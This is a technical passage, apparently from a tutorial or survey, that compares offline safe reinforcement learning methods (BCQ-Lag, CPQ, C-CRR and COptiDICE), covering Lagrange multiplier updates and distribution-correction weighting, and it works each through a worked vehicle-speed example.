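Other online tests found less benefit from PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and plain multiplier updates, even after considerable tuning. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues compared the two rules on eight simulated tasks, at two cost limits each, in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They first trained policies with 25 fixed values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10, ten times each, to find the best value for each limit. The best value depended heavily on both the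 task and the limit.

The plain rule's average reported cost was within the limit in 12 of the 16 settings, compared with 9 each for the PID rule and the best fixed multiplier. On a task in which a simple robot moves to a goal, with a cost limit of 10, the plain rule had a cost of 9.1 and a reward of 6.6, while the PID rule had a cost of 27.5 and a reward of 22.3. The fixed multipliers were also unreliable. On one task, the multiplier selected for a limit of 25 led to a cost of only 4.8.

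Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, which had no derivative term, so their comparison doesn't show what a well-tuned controller could do. Their main tests were also online, with PPO, and each update of $\lambda$ used costs from the current policy. BCQ-Lag must adjust $\lambda$ just as carefully but has only an estimate of the cost, and PID control can't correct errors in that estimate.

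### Why continuous actions can help

Suppose the vehicle can choose any speed $v$ between 0 and 1, with a reward of $1+v$ and a cost of $v^2$ per step. The best speed for a given $\lambda$ maximises $v-\lambda v^2$, so it is $1/(2\lambda)$ when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. A multiplier of 0.913 gives a speed of about 0.548 and a cost of about 0.3. If $\lambda$ is slightly too high, at 1, the speed falls to 0.5 and the cost to 0.25. Small errors in $\lambda$ now lead to small errors in cost, so $\lambda$ can settle and a single policy can meet the limit without randomising.

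This works because each extra unit of speed adds more cost than the one before. If cost rose in proportion to speed, the best speed would again jump from one extreme to the other at $\lambda=1$. The log also has to include middle speeds. If the logged speeds are spread evenly, the nearest of ten candidates is about 0.05 from the target on average, and the perturbation network can close a gap of that size. If the logged speeds cluster near 0 and 1 and $\Phi$ is 0.05, the policy can't reach 0.548.

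Two other features of realistic problems smooth the response. The perturbation network changes by small gradient steps, so the actions it produces change gradually. When a problem has many states with different trade-offs between reward and cost, a small change in $\lambda$ switches the best action in only a few of them.

### The conflict between staying close and staying safe

Xu and colleagues argue that combining an offline method with a Lagrangian penalty limits both cost and distance from the behaviour policy, and that these limits can conflict when the log contains many unsafe actions. Training only on the safe part of the log removes the conflict but discards the transitions with the highest reward. A better policy would combine pieces of safe and unsafe trajectories.

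Xu and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots, with a limit of 30 on the discounted total torque the motors apply. Each dataset contained two million steps, half from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe policy with high reward. BCQ-Lag's cost and reward rose and fell repeatedly during training, which they attribute to a similar conflict between constraints.

That explanation fits BCQ less well than methods with an explicit distance limit. If the logged driver went fast 60% of the time, ten candidates would still include a slow one on 99.4% of steps, so BCQ-Lag could drive safely. The jumps in the two-action example occur even though the logged driving is within the safety limit, so they don't depend on this kind of conflict.

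In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) also object that BCQ holds the policy too close to the logged action frequencies, so that a nearly random log leads to a nearly random policy. How far this is true depends on the number of candidates and on how rare good actions are. If a good action needs suitable torques at six joints, and the log has each of these independently half the time, only one candidate in 64 is good on average. Ten candidates then include a good one on about 15% of steps. The perturbation network can help only if a candidate is already close to a good action.

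Kumar and colleagues proposed an alternative called BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), which is designed to keep the policy to actions found in the dataset but let it change how often it takes them. BEAR compares actions sampled from the policy and from the dataset using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is small when the two samples are similar. The policy maximises its estimated reward while a multiplier keeps this statistic under a threshold. Xu and colleagues also tested BEAR-Lag, which adds a second multiplier for cost. They found that the two multipliers rose in turn as training shifted between the two constraints, until the penalties outweighed the reward. Liu and colleagues include both BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag in OSRL, the software package for their benchmark.

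### CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Xu and colleagues' own method, constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ), gives a high estimated cost to actions unlike those in the dataset, then ignores the reward of any action whose estimated cost exceeds the cost limit. It does not limit the policy's distance from the data or use a Lagrange multiplier to penalize cost.

The cost critic minimises

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal B}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-\mathcal T^\pi Q_C(s,a)\big)^2\Big]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big].$$

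Here $\mathcal B$ is the dataset and $\mathcal T^\pi Q_C$ is the usual Bellman target. The second term raises the estimated cost of actions drawn from $\nu$, which are meant to be unfamiliar. To find them, CPQ draws several actions from the current policy and passes them through the encoder of a variational autoencoder. CPQ counts an action as unfamiliar if its code is further than a threshold $d$ from the standard normal distribution. The weight $\alpha$ stops rising once the estimated cost of these actions reaches 1.5 times the limit.

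The reward critic then trains on the target

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb 1\big(Q_C(s',a')\le \hat c\big)\,Q_R(s',a')\Big],$$

in which the indicator $\mathbb 1(\cdot)$ is 1 when the estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises the same product,

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B,\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb 1\big(Q_C(s,a)\le\hat c\big)\,Q_R(s,a)\Big].$$

In preliminary tests, Xu and colleagues used the raised cost estimates in the ordinary score $Q_R-\lambda Q_C$, but this worked poorly because those estimates are deliberately wrong.

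CPQ directly fixes the problem of the vehicle's very fast setting, which the log doesn't contain. If the encoder flags that action, CPQ raises its estimated cost towards 45, above the limit of 30, and stops counting its reward. But the proof that CPQ raises such costs far enough doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the behaviour policy takes every unfamiliar action with some small probability, and the logged driver never went very fast.

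The indicator can cause trouble even when the cost critic is exact. Let $p$ again be the share of steps on which the vehicle goes fast. Going slow now and then following the policy has a discounted cost of $99p$, while going fast now has a cost of $1+99p$. When $p$ is below 29.3%, both actions are within the limit and the policy moves towards fast. Between 29.3% and 30.3%, only slow is within the limit and the policy moves back. With small updates, CPQ would therefore settle near 29.3%, which is almost optimal and much better than BCQ-Lag with ten candidates. But above 30.3%, both actions exceed the limit and count as zero, so a policy that starts there gets no signal that slow is safer. In a problem with many states, the policy is less likely to get stuck everywhere at once, because some states may still have actions within the limit.

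Counting an unsafe action's value as zero also works only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. If every step had a reward of −1, zero would be the highest possible value, and the policy would learn to choose unsafe actions.

In the robot tests, CPQ's cost was sometimes below the limit. Xu and colleagues explain that the encoder can mistake familiar actions for unfamiliar ones, which makes the estimated cost of those actions too high. The backups then pass this excess on to the actions that lead to them, and the policy gives up reward it could have earned within the limit. Raising the threshold $d$ would reduce these mistakes, but the encoder would then miss more unfamiliar actions.

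## How does C-CRR work?

C-CRR adds a cost limit to critic regularized regression (CRR). It trains a policy to imitate logged actions, giving more weight to those its critics rate above the policy's average. Lee and colleagues built it as a baseline for COptiDICE and defined it in one paragraph of an appendix. Weighted imitation can produce the mixed policy that BCQ-Lag misses in the vehicle example, but C-CRR adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ using an average that can differ greatly from the policy's expected cost.

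### Imitation weighted by advantage

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from a log, trains a policy to give the logged actions high probability. It copies good and bad actions alike. Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression*, keep this training method but multiply each logged action's contribution by a weight $f$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal B}\big[f(s,a)\,\log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

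The weight depends on the estimated *advantage*, which is how far the critic rates the logged action above the policy's own actions in the same state:

$$\hat A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m Q(s,a^j),\qquad a^j\sim\pi(\cdot|s).$$

The binary weight is 1 if $\hat A$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the policy copies only better-than-average actions. The exponential weight, $\exp(\hat A/\eta)$, keeps every logged action but favours those with a higher advantage. The temperature $\eta$ ($\beta$ in the paper) controls how strongly it favours them. A very high temperature makes all the weights nearly equal, which gives behaviour cloning, while a low one concentrates the policy on the best logged actions.

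The exponential weight comes from maximising the expected Q-value minus $\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the behaviour policy $\mu$. The solution is

$$\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;\mu(a|s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\eta\big).$$

An action that never appears in the log has $\mu=0$, so its probability stays at zero whatever the critic's estimate.

Wang and colleagues tested CRR without a cost limit on nine simulated control tasks. Neither exponential nor binary weights were better on every task. Exponential weights scored higher on making a humanoid run (586 against 412), but binary weights scored higher on making a two-legged walker stand (881 against 797). BCQ did worse than plain cloning on the three hardest tasks, scoring 22 on the humanoid task, where cloning scored 382.

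### Adding the cost limit

C-CRR trains a reward critic and a cost critic with ordinary Bellman backups. Lee and colleagues use the exponential weight and compute $\hat A$ from the combined score $Q_R-\lambda Q_C$.

In the vehicle example, fast scores $1-\lambda$ more than slow, and the log contains one fast step for every four slow ones. The ratio of fast to slow steps under the learned policy is therefore

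$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.2}{0.8}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1-\lambda}{\eta}\Big).$$

At $\eta=1$, the vehicle goes fast 40.5% of the time when $\lambda$ is 0 and 20% when $\lambda$ is 1. Setting $\lambda$ to about 0.46 gives the optimal 30%, with weights of 1.46 for a logged fast step and 0.85 for a slow one.

The share changes smoothly with $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ can settle. With exact costs and the step size of 0.1 from the first example, each update removes about 2% of the remaining error. If the cost critic closes only 1% of its gap per backup, $\lambda$ overshoots, but its swings halve about every 140 updates.

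The temperature determines how sensitive the policy is to $\lambda$:

| Temperature η | Share fast at λ = 0 | λ that gives 30% fast | Share fast if λ is 0.1 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.95 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.73 | 34% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 0.46 | 32% |
| 2 | 29% | none | – |

At a temperature of 2, the policy stays so close to the log that it never reaches the cost limit, and it earns less reward as a result. A high temperature also keeps bad actions in the policy. Suppose the log were 60% slow, 20% fast and 20% idling, with no reward or cost for idling. At $\eta=1$, a policy that goes fast 30% of the time would still idle on about 8% of steps, which lowers its reward from 1.3 to 1.22.

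Binary weights would make the policy jump again whenever $\lambda$ crosses 1. The policy would copy only fast steps when $\lambda$ is below 1, because fast then has a positive advantage, and only slow steps when $\lambda$ is above 1.

C-CRR can learn a safer policy from an unsafe log. If the driver went fast 60% of the time, a multiplier of about 2.25 would reduce that to 30%. But a larger $\lambda$ magnifies differences in $Q_C$ while $\eta$ stays fixed, so a few logged steps can dominate training. The CRR code in d3rlpy, an open-source offline reinforcement learning library, caps each weight at 20. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) instead tests normalising the weights within each batch.

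### Why the weights use a critic

Some related methods weight an action by the return that followed it in the log. Wang and colleagues show the danger with two slot machines. The first pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second always pays 0.9. If two thirds of the logged plays are on the first machine, weighting by observed returns favours it at any temperature, although its average payout is only 0.5. An accurate critic would assign a higher value to the second machine.

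Random costs create the same problem for a constrained method. Half of the vehicle's logged fast steps have no cost. If the weights used observed costs, these steps would keep their full weight however large $\lambda$ became. At $\eta=1$, the policy would go fast on at least 25% of steps, so it could never meet a limit of 0.2. C-CRR avoids this because $Q_C$ averages over fast steps with and without a cost.

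### Where unlogged actions still enter

The imitation loss uses only logged actions, so overrating an action outside the log can't make the policy favour it. This can happen when a policy directly maximises a critic. In the version of the example with a very fast setting, exact weighted imitation never chooses that setting because the driver never used it.

When actions are continuous, a neural policy can favor actions that do not appear in the data. Suppose every logged speed is 0 or 1 and, after weighting, 70% of the data are at 0 and 30% at 1. A single normal distribution fitted to these data has its peak at 0.3, a speed the driver never used. d3rlpy's CRR uses a normal policy of this kind. Lee and colleagues use CRR's original network design, with a mixture of five normal distributions, which can put separate peaks at 0 and 1.

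Any probability the policy gives to unlogged actions still affects the critics through their backups. Suppose the policy gives the very fast setting a 2% probability, and the critic's estimate of that setting's immediate cost is 2.5 too low. Every bootstrapped value is then 0.05 too low, and the error accumulates to about 5, against a discounted limit of 30. This makes the estimates for logged actions wrong too, even though the log records their immediate costs correctly.

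The advantage baseline also uses actions sampled from the policy. With exponential weights, an error in the baseline multiplies the weights of all logged actions in a state by the same factor. Their relative weights stay the same, but the error changes how much that state counts when one network has to fit many states. With binary weights, a baseline that is too high can make every logged action in a state look worse than average, leaving nothing to imitate there. Wang and colleagues also worry that an average over few samples can be too low, which makes a poor action look good. They therefore test a stricter binary filter, which keeps an action only if its estimated value is higher than that of the best sampled action.

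BCQ's filter relies more heavily on the critic than C-CRR's exponential weights do, because the filter takes the best-scoring candidate, while the weights only shift probability among logged actions. In the earlier example of ten actions with a true cost of 1 each, the lowest estimate averaged about 0.23. Exponential weighting over many such actions, with $\lambda=\eta=1$, gives an average estimate of about 0.75, which is still too low but much closer to the true cost. This advantage disappears if $\lambda/\eta$ is large, because the weights then concentrate on the actions with the lowest estimates.

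CRR has an optional step that would make it more like BCQ. When the policy runs, it draws several actions and picks one with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\eta)$. Wang and colleagues call this a critic weighted policy, and d3rlpy uses it in evaluation. Lee and colleagues leave it out of their definition of C-CRR, and adding it after training could make the policy exceed the limit. In the vehicle example, applying it to the combined score with four samples would raise the fast share from 30% to 39%.

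### The multiplier uses the wrong average

The standard rule moves $\lambda$ according to the current policy's expected cost minus the limit. C-CRR instead moves it in the direction of

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]-\hat c,$$

where $d^D$ is the distribution of states and actions in the dataset. $Q_C$ predicts the cost of taking the logged action once and then following the learned policy. Like the average that Xu and colleagues write for BCQ-Lag, this can differ from the expected cost from the start of an episode. Here the first action also comes from the log instead of the policy.

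The formula also appears to mix units. Lee and colleagues define the limit as a per-step average, with values of 0.1 or 0.3 in their control tasks, but a cost critic trained by ordinary backups predicts a discounted total. In the vehicle example, the dataset average is $0.2+99p$. Comparing it directly with 0.3 would raise $\lambda$ to about 6.5 and reduce fast driving to 0.1% of steps. Multiplying $Q_C$ by $1-\gamma$ would fix this, but Lee and colleagues don't mention doing so in the appendix. The instructions for the released code, DeepMind's *constrained optidice* (2022), cover only COptiDICE experiments. The published results don't show whether $Q_C$ was rescaled either, because C-CRR earned less reward than cloning on several tasks but also failed to meet the limit on some datasets.

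With the units corrected, two differences remain. Write $Q_C(s,\pi)$ for the average of $Q_C$ over the policy's actions in state $s$, and $s_0$ for an initial state. The error in the dataset average is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_{d^D}[Q_C(s,\pi)]-\mathbb E_{s_0}[Q_C(s_0,\pi)]}_{\text{different states}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb E_{d^D}[Q_C(s,a)-Q_C(s,\pi)]}_{\text{different first action}}.$$

With one state, the first part is zero. The second is $0.2-0.3=-0.1$, because the logged driver goes fast less often than the policy. The dataset average is therefore 29.9 when the true discounted cost is 30, and the policy settles at going fast 30.1% of the time instead of 30%. This error is negligible because a fast step adds only 1 to the discounted cost. If it added 50, the same difference in behaviour would produce an error of −5.

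The difference in states can hide a much larger violation. Suppose each trip lasts 1,000 steps, and going fast is dangerous only in the first 50, which run through a town. The discounted limit is 10. The driver again goes fast on 20% of steps, for a discounted cost of 7.9, so the log is safe. At $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0$, the learned policy goes fast on 40.5% of the steps in town, and its discounted cost is 16. However, the remaining discounted cost averaged over the dataset is only about 0.43, because 95% of the logged steps come after the town, when no cost remains. Even a policy that always went fast in town would raise this average to about 1. The average is below the limit, so $\lambda$ stays at zero, although a value of about 0.7 would make the policy meet the limit.

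The average would still be too low if the learned policy had collected the log, because most steps would still come after the danger. If the dangerous stretch came late in the trip, the average would be too high, because many logged steps would come shortly before it. The two averages agree when the expected future cost is similar in every logged state and the policy acts much as the logged driver did. This may be roughly true for a robot that walks steadily throughout an episode, but not for a task with a short dangerous phase.

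A better update would average $Q_C$ over the initial states in the dataset, with actions from the current policy. This would require cost estimates for the policy's actions, some of which may not be in the dataset. Averaging over logged actions avoids evaluating $Q_C$ at those actions in the update, but $Q_C$ already depends on the policy's actions through the backups used to train it.

Neither average can correct an inaccurate critic. With the earlier error of −19.8 in the one-state example, $\lambda$ would fall to zero and the policy would go fast 40.5% of the time. The temperature limits the effect of the error here, since BCQ-Lag with ten candidates would go fast 89% of the time at $\lambda=0$. In the OmniSafe benchmark, C-CRR exceeded the limit on all six datasets. According to the benchmark notes, Lagrangian methods are weak offline because the multiplier depends on accurate absolute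 values.

The weights could also be used to estimate cost without a cost critic. At the optimum, the policy goes fast 1.5 times as often as the logged driver, so multiplying the logged cost of 0.2 by 1.5 gives the correct 0.3. But this ratio is only a policy correction, which accounts for how often the policy takes each action in a state, not how often it visits the state. In the town example, the town would still be weighted as 5% of all steps, although those steps make up about 39.5% of the discounted total.

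## How does COptiDICE find a policy by reweighting the dataset?

COptiDICE weights each logged step so that the weighted log resembles the data that the best policy within the cost limit would generate. It then trains a policy to imitate the weighted log. C-CRR also imitates weighted data, but COptiDICE's weights reflect how often a policy visits each state as well as which actions it takes there. COptiDICE can therefore use the same weights to estimate the policy's cost without a cost critic.

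### Using logged steps in place of new ones

A policy's reward and cost per step are averages over its stationary distribution $d^\pi$. Multiplying and dividing by the dataset's distribution $d^D$ turns an average over the policy's experience into an average over the log:

$$V_C(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,C(s,a)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\big[w(s,a)\,C(s,a)\big],\qquad w(s,a)=\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

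The ratio $w$ is the stationary distribution correction. For a vehicle that goes fast 30% of the time, $w$ is $0.3/0.2=1.5$ for a logged fast step and $0.7/0.8=0.875$ for a slow one. With a single state, $w$ equals the policy correction, which already gave the right cost of 0.3.

Unlike the policy correction, $w$ also fixes the error in the town example, where the dangerous steps make up 5% of the log but 39.5% of the discounted total. Even for the driver's own policy, $w$ therefore averages 7.9 in town. Multiplying the logged cost of 0.01 per step by 7.9 gives the correct 0.079, or a discounted total of 7.9. For the same policy, a policy correction would be 1 everywhere and would leave the estimate at 0.01.

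Finding $w$ is difficult because $d^\pi$ depends on where the policy's actions lead. Importance sampling, an older method, avoids $d^\pi$ by multiplying the policy corrections along a whole trajectory, but the product can vary enormously. For the 30% policy, the product over 100 logged steps has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 430. Over 1,000 steps, the variance is above $10^{26}$. The variance of $w$ for a single step is only 0.0625.

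### From evaluating a policy to finding one

*DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) estimates $w$ for a given policy from data collected by unknown policies. Earlier estimators needed the probability of each logged action under the behaviour policy.

DualDICE uses the fact that $\tfrac12 d^D x^2-d^\pi x$ is minimised at $x=d^\pi/d^D$. The second term requires samples from the new policy, so Nachum and colleagues replace $x(s,a)$ with $\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\nu(s',a')]$, where $\nu$ is a learned function. When this difference is averaged over the policy's experience, successive terms cancel and only the value of $\nu$ at the start of an episode remains. That value can be estimated using initial states from the dataset and actions sampled from the policy.

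*AlgaeDICE* (2019) extended this approach from evaluating a policy to improving one. Its training problem is a nested optimisation that maximises over policies, minimises over $\nu$ and maximises over $w$. It also evaluates $\nu(s',a')$ at actions chosen by the policy being trained, and the dataset may not contain those actions.

Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2021) removed the policy from this problem in *OptiDICE* by solving directly for the best policy's correction. Their $\nu$ depends only on the state, so training never evaluates it at an unlogged action. They compared several methods on a problem with one state and continuous actions, where the data covered only part of the action range. OptiDICE kept its policy within the data, while the values of an ordinary actor-critic diverged outside it. AlgaeDICE did no better than the actor-critic when its penalty for leaving the data was small.

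COptiDICE adds a cost limit to OptiDICE. On 15 standard tasks without a cost limit, OptiDICE outscored all eight earlier algorithms in the comparison on seven tasks, including all three mazes. On some others, it scored much lower than the best earlier algorithm, such as 21.8 against 81.1 on a walking task. Researchers are still developing new ways to estimate the underlying ratios, such as the regression method in *Average-DICE* (2025).

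### The problem COptiDICE solves

For a known environment, finding the best policy under a cost limit is a linear program, a problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear. The unknowns are the shares of time $d(s,a)$. Lee and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the dataset:

$$\max_{d\ge0}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d}[R(s,a)]-\alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d^D)$$

subject to

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d}[C(s,a)]\le\hat c,$$

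$$\sum_{a'}d(s',a')=\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s'|s,a)\,d(s,a)+(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')\quad\text{for every }s'.$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of initial states, and $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The last line, the *Bellman flow constraint*, requires the share of time the policy spends in $s'$ to equal the share from steps leading there plus the share from episodes starting there. Without this constraint, the solution could put all its weight on the most rewarding state without including the steps needed to reach it.

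Any $d$ that satisfies the flow constraints belongs to some policy, and the policy follows from it by division:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d(s,a')}.$$

The penalty is an *f-divergence*, which measures the difference between two distributions:

$$D_f(d\,\|\,d^D)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\big[f(w(s,a))\big].$$

The function $f$ is strictly convex and equals zero at $w=1$. One choice is $f(x)=\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, which gives the chi-square divergence and penalises a weight more the further it is from 1. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also applies to changes in how often the policy visits each state, unlike penalties that compare only action probabilities.

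In the vehicle example, the flow constraint only requires the two shares to sum to one. Without the penalty, the program maximises $d_{\text{slow}}+2d_{\text{fast}}$ with $d_{\text{fast}}$ at most 0.3, so its solution is the policy that drives fast 30% of the time. The program finds this mixture directly because its unknowns are shares of time.

### From many constraints to one function

The program as written requires the transition probabilities $T$, which an offline learner doesn't know. COptiDICE removes them in a few steps.

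It first moves the constraints into the objective with Lagrange multipliers. The cost limit has the usual multiplier $\lambda$, and each state's flow constraint has a multiplier $\nu(s)$. Collecting the terms that contain $d(s,a)$ gives

$$e_{\lambda,\nu}(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)+R(s,a)-\lambda C(s,a).$$

This expression has the form of an advantage. If $\nu(s)$ is the value of state $s$, then $e$ is the reward minus the cost weighted by its Lagrange multiplier, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. It is positive when an action does better than $\nu(s)$.

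The next step replaces $d$ with $w\,d^D$, as in the cost estimate above. The whole problem becomes an average over the log:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0,\,\nu}\;\max_{w\ge0}\;\mathbb E_{d^D}\big[w(s,a)\,e_{\lambda,\nu}(s,a)-\alpha f(w(s,a))\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s_0\sim p_0}[\nu(s_0)]+\lambda\hat c.$$

The maximisation over $w$ now separates into one small problem per logged state-action pair. Increasing $w$ gains $e$ per unit and adds $\alpha f'(w)$ to the penalty, where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. The best weight is where the two are equal, or zero if that point is negative:

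$$w^*(s,a)=\max\Big(0,\;(f')^{-1}\big(e_{\lambda,\nu}(s,a)/\alpha\big)\Big).$$

For the chi-square divergence, $f'(x)=x-1$, so the weight is $\max(0,\,1+e/\alpha)$. A logged step with an advantage of zero keeps its weight of 1. Steps with a positive advantage get more weight, and steps with an advantage below $-\alpha$ get none.

Substituting this formula leaves a single function to minimise:

$$L(\lambda,\nu)=\mathbb E_{d^D}\big[w^*e_{\lambda,\nu}-\alpha f(w^*)\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s_0\sim p_0}[\nu(s_0)]+\lambda\hat c.$$

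$L$ is jointly convex in $\lambda$ and $\nu$, so in a tabular problem every local minimum is global. Its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $\hat c-\mathbb E_{d^D}[w^*C]$, the cost limit minus the estimated cost. Minimising $L$ therefore raises $\lambda$ when the estimate exceeds the limit. The usual multiplier rule does the same, but here the estimate comes from reweighted logged costs and is already a per-step average.

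### The vehicle example in numbers

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and the divergence is chi-square. There is only one state, so $\nu$ is a single number, and it appears only in the product $m=(1-\gamma)\nu$. The advantages are $1-m$ for slow and $2-\lambda-m$ for fast. Adding 1 to each gives the weights, $2-m$ for slow and $3-\lambda-m$ for fast.

Minimising over $\nu$ enforces the flow constraint, which here requires the weighted log to sum to one:

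$$0.8(2-m)+0.2(3-\lambda-m)=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=1.2-0.2\lambda.$$

With this value of $m$, the function reduces to a parabola in $\lambda$:

$$L(\lambda)=1.2+0.1\lambda+0.08(1-\lambda)^2.$$

Its minimum is at $\lambda=0.375$, where $m$ is 1.125.

| Action | Share of log | Advantage $e$ | Weight $w$ | Share under new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80% | −0.125 | 0.875 | 70% |
| Fast | 20% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 30% |

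The policy has a reward of 1.3 per step and a cost of 0.3. The minimum of $L$ is 1.269, which is the reward minus a penalty of 0.031.

For a given $\lambda$, the share of fast steps is $0.2+0.16(1-\lambda)/\alpha$. This share changes smoothly with $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ can settle, as it can in C-CRR. An error of 0.1 in $\lambda$ changes the share by 1.6 percentage points at $\alpha=1$ and by 16 points at $\alpha=0.1$. The multiplier that satisfies the limit is $1-0.625\alpha$, which approaches the unpenalised value of 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks. When $\alpha$ is above 1.6, the penalty alone keeps cost under the limit. At $\alpha=2$, for instance, $\lambda$ is zero and the vehicle goes fast 28% of the time.

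The exact method can find a safe policy even from an unsafe log. If the driver had gone fast 60% of the time, a multiplier of 2.25 would weight fast steps by 0.5 and slow steps by 1.75, which again gives 30% fast steps. The penalty only lowers the objective, while the cost limit is a constraint that the policy must meet. Violations of the limit therefore come from errors in the estimates or the training.

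### Choosing the divergence

With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $f(x)=x\log x$ and the weight is $\exp(e/\alpha-1)$. This resembles C-CRR's exponential weight and gives the same multiplier, about 0.46, in the vehicle example at $\alpha=1$. In problems with many states, the two methods differ because $\nu$ has to satisfy the flow constraints, whereas C-CRR computes its advantages from critics.

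Exponential weights can become too large to train with. Lee, Jeon and colleagues warn that they explode when $e/\alpha$ is in the tens. At 30, the exponential weight is about four trillion, while the chi-square weight is 31. But with the chi-square divergence, a step stops contributing to the gradient once its weight reaches zero, because small changes in $\nu$ no longer affect the weight.

Their compromise uses an exponential for negative advantages and a straight line for positive ones:

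$$w=\begin{cases}\exp(e/\alpha)&\text{if }e<0,\\1+e/\alpha&\text{if }e\ge0.\end{cases}$$

COptiDICE uses this compromise for its simulated robots and the plain chi-square for small tabular problems. In the vehicle example, switching to the compromise lowers $\lambda$ only slightly, from 0.375 to about 0.367. The weights stay the same because the cost limit fixes the share of fast steps.

The best $\alpha$ depends on the task and the amount of data. Lee and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for each of their robot domains. In the tabular tests, they set $\alpha$ to one divided by the number of logged trajectories, so the penalty weakened as the data grew.

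### What happens outside the data

The estimate of $e$ for a logged step uses the step's reward, its cost, and the values of $\nu$ at the states before and after it. Unlike a Q-learning backup, it doesn't need a value for the policy's next action. The very fast setting, which the logged driver never used, therefore doesn't appear in $L$, so COptiDICE can't overrate it.

The derivation assumes that $d^D$ is positive everywhere, which no realistic dataset satisfies. Lee and colleagues show that without this assumption, the same calculation solves a *reduced* CMDP, which contains only the states and actions in the dataset and uses the transition frequencies observed there. Its solution is the best policy within the dataset, apart from the effect of the penalty.

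The reduced problem may leave few actions to choose from. In one set of tests on randomly generated problems with four actions, the data-collection policy used only one, two or three of them in each state. With one action per state, no algorithm could improve on that policy, because the data contained no alternative. The algorithms improved on it more with three actions than with two.

The reduced problem may also have no safe solution. If the log contained only fast steps, $L$ would be $2-0.7\lambda$, which has no minimum, so $\lambda$ would increase without limit.

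A log can also contain a state only as the end point of a step, for example where a recording stops, so the reduced problem has a way into that state but no way out. With a tabular $\nu$, minimising $L$ lowers $\nu$ there until the steps leading to it have zero weight. OptiDICE avoids this at genuine terminal states by making each one loop back to itself forever.

In continuous problems, almost every logged state is unique, so the reduced problem, taken literally, would consist of unconnected trajectories. A neural network for $\nu$ connects them by giving similar values to similar states. This lets the method combine parts of different trajectories, but it brings back the risk of extrapolating between states. If the network overestimates $\nu$ at a next state by 0.2 relative to the current one, the chi-square weight rises by about $0.2/\alpha$, or 2 when $\alpha$ is 0.1. That error is less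 than 0.2% of $\nu$ in the vehicle example, where $\nu$ is 112.5 at $\gamma=0.99$.

An error shared by every state does less damage. Adding 20 to $\nu$ everywhere changes $e$ by only $-0.2$, because the amounts added to the two states' values nearly cancel. The weights average 1 at any discount factor, whereas a critic's values grow as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Lee, Jeon and colleagues found that OptiDICE stayed stable on robot tasks with $\gamma$ at 0.999, 0.9999 and 1, while CQL, the critic-based method they compared it with, easily became unstable as $\gamma$ increased.

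Using only logged actions doesn't remove sampling error either. If a small log contains too few costly fast steps, the estimated cost of fast driving will still be too low. The full COptiDICE algorithm therefore constrains an upper bound on the estimated cost.

### Turning weights into a policy

The weights apply to steps that are already in the log, so they can't directly choose an action in a new state. In a small problem, the policy follows by multiplying each action's logged share by its weight and rescaling, as in the vehicle table. With continuous actions, the rescaling requires an integral that is too hard to compute. COptiDICE instead trains a policy network by weighted imitation:

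$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\big[w^*(s,a)\log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

This is CRR's training loss with a different weight. Multiplying all the weights in one state by the same number doesn't change the best policy there, so the factor of 7.9 in town doesn't affect the ideal choice of speed. The factor does make the network fit the town more closely than the rest of the trip.

Lee, Jeon and colleagues had rejected weighted imitation for OptiDICE because it worked poorly in practice. When the best policy differs greatly from the logged one, few logged steps have substantial weight, so the network has little data to learn from. If the best policy always went fast, for example, only a fifth of the vehicle's log would contribute to training. A state in which every logged action has zero weight would contribute nothing.

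OptiDICE instead trains the policy on all logged states, using actions that the policy proposes. This needs a second network to estimate $w$ for those actions and a third that imitates the behaviour policy to keep the proposals close to the data. Some proposed actions may not be in the log, so this step depends on extrapolation in a way that weighted imitation does not. COptiDICE returns to weighted imitation and uses the same policy network design as C-CRR.

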